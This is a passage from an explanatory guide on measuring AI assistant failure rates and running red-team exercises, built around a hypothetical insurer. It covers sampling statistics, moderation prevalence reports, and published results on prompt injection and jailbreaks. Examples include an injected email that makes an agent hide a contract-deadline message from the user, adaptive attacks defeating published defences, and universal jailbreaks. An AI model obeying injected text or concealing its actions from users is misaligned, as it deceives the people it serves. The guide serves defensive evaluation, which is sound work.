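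The unflagged answers account for about a fifth of the estimated failures but three-quarters of the variance. Each failure that reviewers find among them represents 188 answers, while each one found among the flagged answers represents 30. If reviewers had found 10 failures among the unflagged answers instead of 8, the estimated total would have risen by 376. Additional reviews would therefore reduce the margin of error more if they covered unflagged answers. Reviewing another 1,000 of these would cut it from 0.60 to 0.47 percentage points, while reviewing another 1,000 flagged answers would cut it only to 0.54.

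Stratifying the sample by detector flag reduces the number of reviews needed. A simple random sample of 1,400 answers would have had a margin of error of about one percentage point, and matching the stratified result would have taken about 4,000 reviews. The detector's flags are useful for choosing which answers to review, even though they are a poor measure of the failure rate.

Reviewers' mistakes matter most where failures are rare. If reviewers wrongly rejected 0.5% of sound answers, those errors would account for about five of the eight failures in the unflagged sample. Someone senior should recheck all eight, which takes an hour. Rechecking a random sample of 100 answers that the reviewers passed would give some idea of what they missed.

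### Correcting the flag rate for known errors

Based on the same review, the detector caught an estimated 6,240 of 7,744 failures, a sensitivity of 81%, and wrongly flagged about 3% of sound answers. Next month the insurer could use these rates to correct the dashboard without another full review.

Let $F$ be the flag rate, $\theta$ the true failure rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $q$ the specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. Dividing the earlier formula for the expected number of flags by the number of answers gives $F = s\theta + (1-q)(1-\theta)$, and solving for $\theta$ gives

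$$\theta = \frac{F + q - 1}{s + q - 1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models acting as judges. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, a flag rate of 6% gives an estimated true rate of $0.03/0.77$, or 3.9%.

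When failures are rare, the corrected rate is sensitive to small errors in the specificity estimate. With a 6% flag rate, the corrected rate would be 5.1% if the true specificity were 98%, but 2.6% if it were 96%. With a specificity below 94%, the formula gives a negative rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one film catalogue were negative because the specificity was estimated from three labelled cases.

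Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates. Its core is the variance

$$\frac{1}{(s+q-1)^2}\left[\frac{F(1-F)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q(1-q)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of answers that the machine judged, and people labelled $m_0$ sound answers and $m_1$ failures to test it. With 1,000 sound answers and 200 failures, the insurer's margin would be about 1.4 points, more than twice that of the sampled review. Nearly all of it comes from the specificity. A team that wants to reuse the correction should therefore label plenty of sound answers, though it's tempting to collect only failures.

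Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected machine judge estimates the failure rate better than a random sample that uses the same number of human labels. The judge's advantage is greatest when about half the outputs fail. At a failure rate of 3.9%, by their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need both to exceed about 97% to do better than the random sample. None of the seven judges they tested on a public collection of chatbot comparisons was accurate enough to do better.

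A judge's error rates measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality by the denominator $s+q-1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. One judge scored 0.53 on biology answers from one model and 0.18 on those from another. Sharing error rates between models produced a confident but wrong estimate of which of two models was better.

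The insurer could make the same mistake after an upgrade. Suppose 5% of the new model's answers are unsupported, but they are phrased so smoothly that the detector catches only half of them. The flag rate falls to 5.35%. If the insurer still corrects for a sensitivity of 80%, it estimates that 3.1% of answers are unsupported. It then reports a fall from 3.9%, although the true rate has risen to 5%.

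### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the sensitivity or specificity. A machine labels everything, people label a random sample, and the sample shows how far off the machine's average is. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Z + \lambda\,(\bar g_{\text{rest}} - \bar g_{\text{sample}}),$$

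where $\bar Z$ is the failure rate that people find in the sample, $\bar g_{\text{sample}}$ is the machine's rate on the same answers, $\bar g_{\text{rest}}$ is its rate on all the others, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the machine gets.

Suppose people find 60 failures in a random sample of 1,500 answers, or 4.0%. A language model marks 78 of the same answers, or 5.2%, including 51 of the 60 failures. It marks 5.0% of the month's other answers, so the sample has a slightly higher share of suspicious answers than the rest of the month. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $4.0 + (5.0 - 5.2) = 3.8\%$, with a margin of 0.8 points. The best weight is about 0.65, which gives 3.9% and a margin of 0.7 points. With human labels alone, the margin would be 1.0 points, and reducing it to 0.7 would take more than 3,000 labels in total.

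The model overstated the failure rate by more than a percentage point, but this did not bias the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that for any fixed $\lambda$, the bias in the model's labels appears in both terms and cancels. A less accurate model saves less human labeling, and one whose labels are unrelated to the truth saves none, as the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirm. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a guide to the method, lists language model evaluation among the method's main uses.

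The cancellation requires the human-labelled sample to come from the same population as the other answers. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the failure rates differ. Suppose the insurer reuses an old set of human labels in which 10% of answers were failures, with $\lambda = 1$ and a detector of 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity. If 4% of this month's answers are failures, the method will report 5.4%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the correct figure of 4% if the detector's error rates hadn't changed. Prediction-powered inference is safer with a fresh random sample each month, and Rogan–Gladen is better suited to a fixed set of labelled cases and a stable detector.

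### Violations that reviewers never find

Suppose the insurer's policy-violation detector flags 500 conversations in a month. Reviewers read 3,000 of the other 199,500 at random and find no violations. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ reviews would be $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$. This falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3, so the 95% upper limit is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

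By the rule of three, the upper limit for 3,000 reviews is 0.1%, or about 200 unflagged violations a month. The insurer's 41 confirmed violations in April could therefore be almost all that occurred, or as few as one in six.

Stronger claims require many more reviews. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 reviews without a single violation. That is six weeks of the insurer's entire traffic and, at two minutes per review, 10,000 hours of work. A language model could do all the reviews cheaply, but if the true rate were 1 in 100,000, even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce about ten false alarms for every real violation. People would still have to find out how many violations the model missed.

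Some rules can be checked without sampling. The payment ledger lists every refund, so a program can compare all 1,900 with the £20 limit. For rules that require judgment, the insurer could concentrate its reviews on risky conversations and correct for this afterwards, as Dobi and colleagues do at Pinterest. Their system gives each item a chance of selection based on its number of views and a risk score. It then divides by that chance when estimating the total, so an item ten times as likely to be sampled counts for a tenth as much. At the same cost, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based only on views.

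Concentrating the reviews weakens any guarantee about the conversations that looked safe. If the insurer spends 2,000 of its 3,000 reviews on 10,000 risky conversations, it has 1,000 left for the remaining 189,500. Even if reviewers find no violations in those 1,000, the rate could still be 0.3%, or nearly 570 violations. The method works well when the risk score is good, and a team that doubts its score should keep a larger share of its reviews for ordinary conversations.

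### What YouTube and Meta publish

Social media companies publish both enforcement counts, which measure how much content they removed, and prevalence, which is the share of all views that went to content breaking their rules. They estimate prevalence by sampling views and having the content reviewed. YouTube (2021) estimated its rate at 0.16% to 0.18% when it first published one. In the same announcement, it reported removing over 83 million videos since 2018. The removal count doesn't show how often people viewed violating content, because a removed video may have had no views or a million.

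Counts also depend on how removals are recorded. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, YouTube revised one quarter's comment removals from 843 million to 894 million because of bugs in the reporting system. In 2025 it stopped counting a removed channel more than once if the channel had broken several rules. Counts can also include mistaken removals. Meta's *Precision* explains how the company samples its removals to see how many were justified, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the average share at around 91% on Facebook, so about one removal in eleven was wrong.

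The proactive rate, the share of removed content that software found before any user reported it, is easy to misread as the share of all violating content that was removed. Facebook (2021) said this rate had risen from 23.6% to over 97% for hate speech, but conceded that the figure "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Around the same time, according to Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*, leaked documents showed that the company's own researchers thought it acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech. Both figures can be correct. If users post 100,000 hateful messages and the company removes 4,000, of which software found 3,880, the proactive rate is 97% but 96% of the messages are still in place. The insurer would invite the same misreading if it announced that its detector had found 97% of confirmed failures when nobody reads unflagged conversations.

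Meta's *Prevalence* describes a method close to the insurer's sampled review. Meta draws more views from places where violations are more likely, may have two people label a sampled view and a third break ties, and publishes a 95% range. For very rare violations it gives only an upper limit, such as 0.04%, which the rule of three would give after 7,500 views without a violation. Because Facebook (2019) sampled views, a post with a million views was a million times more likely to be sampled than a post with one, which is right if harm grows with exposure. User reports can't replace sampling, since Dobi and colleagues found that they correlate only weakly with prevalence.

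A change in measured prevalence may still come from a change in how it is measured. On Instagram, the figure for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) had given the same explanation for most of several earlier increases. Meta also said its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. In the next one, the figure for nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models that improved enforcement, but the new measuring tools might explain part of the fall. Labelling one month's sample by both the old and new methods would separate the effect of enforcement from that of measurement.

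The rules can change as well. Google's *Transparency Report* says that YouTube's rate will rise if its guidelines expand to cover new kinds of content, and stricter rules on gambling did raise it slightly in 2025. The NZ Herald observed that the rate depends on YouTube's own rulings, so it may fall if the company judges fewer videos to be violations, and that no independent auditor checked the data. The insurer is in the same position because it writes its own rules and employs its own reviewers. It could let an outsider relabel a random part of its sample.

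In early 2025, Meta relaxed its rules and reduced enforcement, and it later reported half as many enforcement mistakes. Social Media Today argued that a company that removes less will inevitably make fewer wrong removals but let more harmful content through. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that removals fell while the prevalence of violent content rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09%. Anyone who used removals to measure harm would have concluded that Facebook had become safer.

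Prevalence averages over everyone, so it can also hide problems concentrated in one group. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes an outside count in which threatening comments aimed at US lawmakers rose from 1,800 to 7,600 after the change. The count doesn't include the total number of comments, but a few thousand threats would barely change a percentage of all views on Facebook. If the insurer's assistant failed mostly with customers who write in poor English, an overall rate of 3.9% would also hide that, and the insurer would need to sample those customers separately.

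## Running a red-team exercise whose results can serve as evidence

The hypothetical insurer can sample conversations to learn how often its assistant fails with ordinary customers. To learn what a determined fraudster could achieve, it has to attack its own assistant, because a real fraudster may not have tried yet.

The insurer might run a red-team exercise to find flaws in the assistant or to estimate how well it resists attack. A single successful attack is enough to prove that a flaw exists. To estimate resistance, the insurer has to decide before the exercise starts who will attack, what they want and how often they will try.

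### When testers find nothing

A red team can't guarantee that a system has no weaknesses, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in its account of a 2024 workshop on AI testing. The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on the effort behind it. Suppose two of the insurer's employees spend an afternoon on 60 attempts, nearly all of them variations on one idea and none with an attachment. Three specialists who know how the assistant's defences work then spend two weeks on 3,000 attempts. If neither team succeeds, both can truthfully report "no successful attacks". The specialists' result is much better evidence, but readers can tell only if the report gives the hours, the attempts and the testers' experience.

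A red team can also miss a weakness by chance. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 60 attempts will all fail about 30% of the time. That figure assumes the attempts are independent. If they are 60 variations on one idea, they are closer to a single attempt, and the chance that they all fail is higher.

CSET suggests including an unguarded version of the model for comparison. Suppose 100 attacks all fail against the insurer's assistant, but 35 succeed when the team repeats them in a test environment with the injection filter switched off. The filter evidently stopped those 35. If all 100 had failed again, the exercise would be no evidence that the filter works, because either the model resists such attacks by itself or the attacks were poor.

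### The attacker, the harms and the target

Microsoft's red team describes each of its operations in terms of the system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). The actor can be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. For the insurer, the obvious actor is a dishonest customer who can type messages, attach files and read the replies.

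The insurer also has to decide how much access to give the testers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between attackers who have full access to a model's internals, those who see the scores it gives to possible outputs, and those who see only the finished text. A dishonest customer sees only the text. Finding no successful attack is more convincing when testers had more access, but an attack that relied on the extra access is weaker evidence of what customers could do.

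Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend choosing the harms first and working backwards to the attacks that could cause them. The insurer might choose three: an undeserved refund, a refund above £20, and the disclosure of another customer's details. It should write down what counts as success for each before testing begins, and divide the attempts among them, for instance 200 each. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues) reviewed six exercises and found that some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Harms that take more work may then go untested.

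The team then chooses whether to test the whole application or the model alone. In one of Microsoft's operations, the testers used one injection to discover the names of internal functions, a second to make the system write a script that ran them, and then the script to extract private data. Testing the model alone would not have uncovered that route. Model-only testing can also produce false alarms. For example, the insurer's model might approve a £500 refund that the payment tool then blocks because of the £20 limit. To support a claim about customers' money, the team needs to attack a copy of the complete assistant, with the same filters, documents and limits as the real one but with simulated payments.

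### People, programs and the number of attempts

Programs can make thousands of attempts with little effort, but people are better at noticing unusual weaknesses. Microsoft's team built an automated tool because it had too many products to test by hand, but it still considers human testers crucial. The UK AI Security Institute also combines the two. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the institute's red team used a custom algorithm to send an AI system thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making a lethal mixture.

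On a small budget, the insurer could have people look for promising approaches for a week and then have a program generate variations on them. It should report the human and automated results separately, because 5,000 automated attempts will far outweigh 200 human ones when combined.

The team should also set the number of attempts or hours in advance. If it stops whenever it has a success worth reporting, its success rate will partly reflect when it stopped. The team should repeat a successful attack several times to learn how reliably the attack works.

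### Judging an attack and recording it

A program can judge whether an attempt to obtain a refund succeeded by checking the test ledger for a payment. A person or another language model may be needed to judge whether the assistant disclosed personal details. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges are machine-learning models too, so an attack can fool the judge as well as the system under test. They checked their successful attacks by hand. The insurer could have people check every attack judged a success and a random sample of those judged failures.

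A finding is only useful later if someone else can repeat it. This invented record would make that possible:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Customer with a chat account who sees only the replies |
| Target | Complete assistant, with versions of the model, filter and documents; filter threshold 0.7 |
| Goal and rule for success | Refund on a false claim; the test ledger shows a payment |
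| Effort | Experienced tester; 40 minutes; 23rd attempt |
| Input | Full conversation and the original invoice file |
| Result | £18 paid; 12 of 20 replays also succeeded |
| Weakness | The filter didn't read text inside images |
| Repair and owner | Filter now reads images; payments team |
| Retest | 0 of 20 replays and 1 of 30 new variations succeeded |

Replaying the attack before the repair gives the team a baseline for the retest. An attack that worked in 12 of 20 replays would almost never fail 20 times in a row by chance. If it worked only one time in ten, it would fail 20 times in a row 12% of the time without any repair, and the team would need 29 consecutive failures to bring that probability below 5%.

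Replaying the original attack shows only whether the repair stops that attack. One of the 30 variations still succeeded, so the insurer's repair was incomplete. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes both kinds of retest, one against jailbreaks from earlier testing and one using new rounds of automated attacks.

The retest has to cover the version that customers will use. The UK institute found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking, and OpenAI then updated them several times. The Decoder reports that a configuration issue in the institute's version prevented it from verifying how well the final configuration worked. The institute's finding is good evidence that the earlier safeguards had a flaw, but there is no comparable evidence that the updates fixed it.

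Feffer and colleagues propose a longer list of questions for planning and documenting an exercise. Some concern the team, such as how the organisers chose the testers, what incentives the testers had and what blind spots they might share. If the insurer pays its testers per success, for example, they will probably concentrate on whatever is easiest to break.

### A public competition against 13 models

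The security company Gray Swan ran a large public competition in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, written with staff from the institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI models.

Participants attacked AI agents, models that can use tools to carry out tasks, in 41 scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. To succeed, most attacks had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Programs checked the actions, and a language model scored the replies.

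The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648, or 3.2%, succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini in all 37. The organisers hid the models' names, and most models faced a similar number of attackers, so the differences probably come from the models. More capable models weren't reliably more resistant.

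A small exercise can establish little about a strong model. A team that makes 100 attempts will find nothing 61% of the time if the success rate is 0.5%, but will almost always find something if the rate is 8.5%.

The requirement to hide the attack also widened the gap between the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those cases. Opus 4.5 hid the action in only 24% of the cases where it took it, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate was 17 times that of Opus under the competition's definition, but about eight times when counting actions alone. The insurer should count actions, because an undeserved refund costs the same whether or not the assistant mentions it.

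Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights this asymmetry. If the insurer collects its attacks on a weak model, it could therefore get a falsely reassuring result when it tests a strong one.

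Some attacks carried over to other scenarios and models with hardly any change. One participant wrote 63 near-identical attacks that presented the task as a simulation, and these covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Finding such an attack may therefore depend on whether one particular person takes part in the exercise.

Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked for developers' separate filters to be switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not as frequencies to expect in real use. The attackers' knowledge supports that description, but the rates average over everyone who took part, including beginners, and a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. An expert with the same knowledge might well do better than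 the average. The organisers also judged each attack only once, and some failed when repeated on the same model.

The models in that competition are now about a year old. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times and started a three-week contest against agents in the form customers use.

### When attackers adapt to the defences

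A fixed list of attacks is easy to run and gives every version of a system the same test, but the results can greatly overstate how secure the system is. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had let through almost no attacks in their developers' own tests.

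Their automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes an attack, tries it, scores the response and uses the score to choose and modify the next attempt. In one version, a language model suggests the modifications, and in another, the attacking model is trained on the scores. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 people.

Two of the defences try to keep a model focused on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Attacks from a standard list had success rates as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors in the study let through over 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Liu's comparison also included PIGuard,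 but used fixed attacks.

This is partly because developers often build a defence using known attacks and then test it on similar ones. The insurer can still use a fixed list of attacks to check that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability, but it shouldn't present the result as an estimate of how the assistant would fare against someone who studies its defences.

One defence runs the model twice, the second time with a dummy request, and looks for suspicious similarities between the two runs. Automated attacks beat it 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% of the time with that information. An insurer that keeps its filter's design secret may therefore gain less protection than it expects.

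These percentages don't measure a fraudster's chance of success, because the researchers gave themselves advantages a fraudster may not have. They allowed themselves plenty of computing power, and in the tests of detectors the attacking program had access to the detector's confidence score, which the insurer's customers can't see. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. A filter that takes an attacker two days to break may be good enough when the attacker would gain only an £18 refund, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attacks.

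The human participants, as a group, broke every case in a selected set, and the automated search broke 69%. The group was credited with a case if any one member broke it, so the result supports recruiting many testers but doesn't show that a typical tester outperforms a program.

### Time and cost to the first success

If skilled attackers eventually break every system, a red-team exercise can still distinguish strong systems from weak ones by recording how long the attackers take, rather than only whether they succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For each model, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to comply with a whole range of requests it should refuse, in this case about biological misuse. The jailbreak for the first model took 10 minutes to find and used a publicly known vulnerability.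 The one for the second took more than seven hours and required a new method.

A single time for a whole model would be misleading. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) gives typical times from the institute's tests: five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also says that some providers' latest models take about 30 minutes and others about five hours. The insurer would likewise need separate times for refunds and personal details.

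More recent results are also measured in hours. The Decoder reports that the institute developed its jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied for the test. For the next model, GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to OpenAI documentation cited by the security vendor Penligent. These results don't show that safeguards have weakened since the seven-hour result, because that result concerned biology, not hacking.

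The time one tester takes to succeed once is a rough measure, even if the tester's skill stays the same. Successes in the Gray Swan competition accumulated at a fairly steady rate. If the same is true of an expert who needs seven hours on average, the expert has a 13% chance of succeeding within one hour and a 14% chance of needing more than 14 hours. The same system could therefore plausibly produce a single result of one hour or 14 hours.

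The insurer could get a better estimate from five testers with eight hours each. Suppose three succeed, after two, three and seven hours, and the other two run out of time. Together the five spend 28 hours attacking and have three first successes, or one for roughly every nine hours. Averaging only the three successful times would give four hours, but that leaves out the testers who had the most trouble.

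Money is another way to measure effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, up to an estimated cost of $14,000.

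FAR.AI combined known jailbreaks with some of its own into about 1,500 attacks, but it did not include attackers who adjust their next attempt after a refusal. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that FAR.AI's Adam Gleave therefore regards the test as a minimum standard. The institute's successful attacks on GPT-5.6 before launch suggest why, although OpenAI had blocked the specific attacks the institute reported by the time the model came out. The $14,000 is what it cost to run that set of attacks without success, and a skilled person might succeed for less.

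### The dispute over what red teaming is for

Bullwinkel and colleagues state that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark measures harms that someone has already defined, while a red team can discover new ones. To find out whether a persuasive language model could run telephone scams, Microsoft's testers connected one to speech software and built a working demonstration. An existing benchmark would not have prompted this test. The seriousness of a failure also depends on what people use the model for, since the same model could help write short stories or summarise patients' records.

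Feffer and colleagues argue that offering red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them. The six exercises they reviewed had different and often vague aims, and the organisers of only three published specific examples of harmful behaviour. A regulator who hears only that a company red-teamed its model can't tell what the company tested or what it would have considered a failure. Their criticism is of how companies and policymakers use the term. They accept that red teaming can be valuable and that companies may do it well in private.

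Developers still need some basis for deciding whether a model is ready for release, and attack results let them compare it with its predecessor. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests for hacking, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. How much of that gap reflects better resistance to attack depends on where the attacks came from. If testers collected some of them by breaking the older model, the comparison favours the new one, because those attacks were selected for succeeding against the older model. The comparison would be fairer if testers developed new attacks against both models with equal effort.

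The Microsoft team's objection is strongest against treating the results of open-ended exploration as a score. It is weaker against a planned exercise with fixed goals and a recorded number of attempts, which is a kind of measurement. The insurer could do both by giving its testers a week to explore freely, repairing whatever they find, and then bringing in new testers for 600 planned attempts. Before the planned attempts start, it could decide to delay the release if more than three of them produce an undeserved payment. This would also answer part of Feffer and colleagues' complaint, because an outsider could see what would have counted as failing.

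Passing would support the release of that version only. CSET describes red-team results as a snapshot under specific conditions, and a new model, a different filter or a more skilled team could change them. If the insurer replaces the model a month later, it needs to run the planned attempts again.

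## Calculating and comparing attack success rates

Suppose the invented insurer's testers carry out their 600 planned attempts. They have 30 goals, ten for each of the three harms, and try each goal in 20 fresh conversations. They achieve three of the refund goals 12 times each and never achieve the other 27 goals. The insurer had decided to delay the release if it saw more than three undeserved payments, so it delays the release. To compare this version with the next one, the insurer also needs a rate. It could report that 6% of attempts succeeded (36 of 600) or that the testers achieved 10% of their goals (3 of 30).

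People call both figures an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that jailbreak studies usually report a share of goals, not a share of attacks as the name suggests. The 3.2% from the Gray Swan competition was a share of attempts, so it can't be compared with the insurer's 10%.

### Four choices behind the rate

A success rate is an estimate of a probability, and that probability depends on four choices:

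- *The success criterion* is the rule that an ideal expert would apply to each response. Many responses fall between success and failure. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), for example, people had labelled some jailbreaks "partially successful", and the comparison counted these as successes.
- *The distribution of goals* describes what attackers want and how often they want it. The insurer gave equal weight to three harms, but real fraudsters may care only about refunds.
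- *The conditions* cover the attacker's knowledge and tools, and the target's settings and safeguards.
- *The combination rule* turns several attempts at a goal into one verdict. A goal might count as achieved if a single attempt succeeds, or if any of 20 does.

The same model can have very different attack success rates under different test conditions. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

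In symbols, let $g$ be a goal drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, let $R_1, \dots, R_k$ be the system's responses to $k$ attempts at it, and let $s$ be 1 for a response that meets the success criterion and 0 otherwise. The true rate for $k$ attempts is

$$\alpha_k = \Pr_{g \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, s(R_j) = 1 \text{ for at least one } j \le k \,\big].$$

The rate a red team reports is an estimate of $\alpha_k$ based on a judge and a list of goals, because the team has neither $s$ nor $\mathcal{D}$.

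### Two conditions for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the quantities the rates are meant to measure. In their example, a medical trial compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its own quantity.

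Developers' published results often don't meet the first condition. In 2026, VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents. Anthropic gave injection results for four kinds of use and for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. A buyer can't use these documents to rank the three companies' models.

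Using the same procedure for both systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. To compare toxic speech in English and French, researchers need the same definition of toxicity but different test materials. A shared procedure can still produce invalid results, for example if its judge makes more mistakes on one system than on the other.

### What repeated attempts do

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

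$$1 - (1-p)^k .$$

With $p = 2\%$, this comes to 87% after 100 attempts. But the average is also 2% if attempts succeed 20% of the time for one goal in ten and never for the rest. The rate after 100 attempts is then only 10%, because repeated attempts don't help with the other goals.

For goals with different probabilities $p_i$, the expected share achieved is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^k$ over all the goals. This is never higher than the figure from putting the average $p$ into the formula. Results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan test, which appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, show how large the difference can be:

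| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goals succeed 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| One goal in ten succeeds 20% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5, if all goals were equally hard | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, as measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |

After 100 attempts, attacks had still failed on more than a third of the goals, although the equal-difficulty formula predicts failure on only about 1%. Applying that formula to the single-attempt rate of 4.7% would have badly overestimated what a persistent attacker could do, but treating 4.7% as the whole risk would have underestimated it by even more.

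The insurer's 27 unbroken goals may still be achievable. If each attempt at a goal has a 2% chance of success, 20 attempts in a row will all fail about two times in three. The 10% is therefore the success rate within 20 attempts per goal, and the insurer should label it that way.

Several researchers try to predict the success rate over many attempts from the results of a few. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that the goals' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. When the number of attempts $k$ is large, the share of goals still unbroken shrinks in proportion to $k^{-a}$. If $a$ is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves that share. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) combines several Beta distributions, and its estimates from five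 trials per task were close to reference results from 80 trials. However, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success rates don't follow a clean power law like $k^{-a}$, and proposes a different distribution. Predicting from 20 attempts to 40 is probably safe, but a prediction for 10,000 depends heavily on the goals with tiny success probabilities, and 20 attempts provide almost no information about those.

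All of this assumes that the attacker doesn't learn. A fraudster who changes the invoice after each refusal may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, so repeating one attack 100 times can underestimate the risk from 100 attempts by a person.

### Clever attacks and simple repetition

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported success rates of 0.89 for a new jailbreak method and 0.31 for an established one. The new method varied the settings that control how a model generates text. It used 49 settings with eight responses each, and a scoring program picked the most promising of the 392 responses. The established method used 500 steps to improve a string of characters added to the request, but produced only one response. Even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries, so the comparison can't show which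 method is better. A fairer one would have given the established method 392 tries too, using strings from different steps.

They then ran their own experiment to test whether the settings mattered. On one model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under nearly all settings, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose with temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Raising the temperature made success less likely for many requests but gave a small chance of success to others that had almost never succeeded. If one request never succeeds and another succeeds 40% of the time, the average is 20%, and 49 tries at each will almost certainly succeed on only the second. If both succeed 20% of the time, the average is the same, but 49 tries at each will almost certainly succeed on both.

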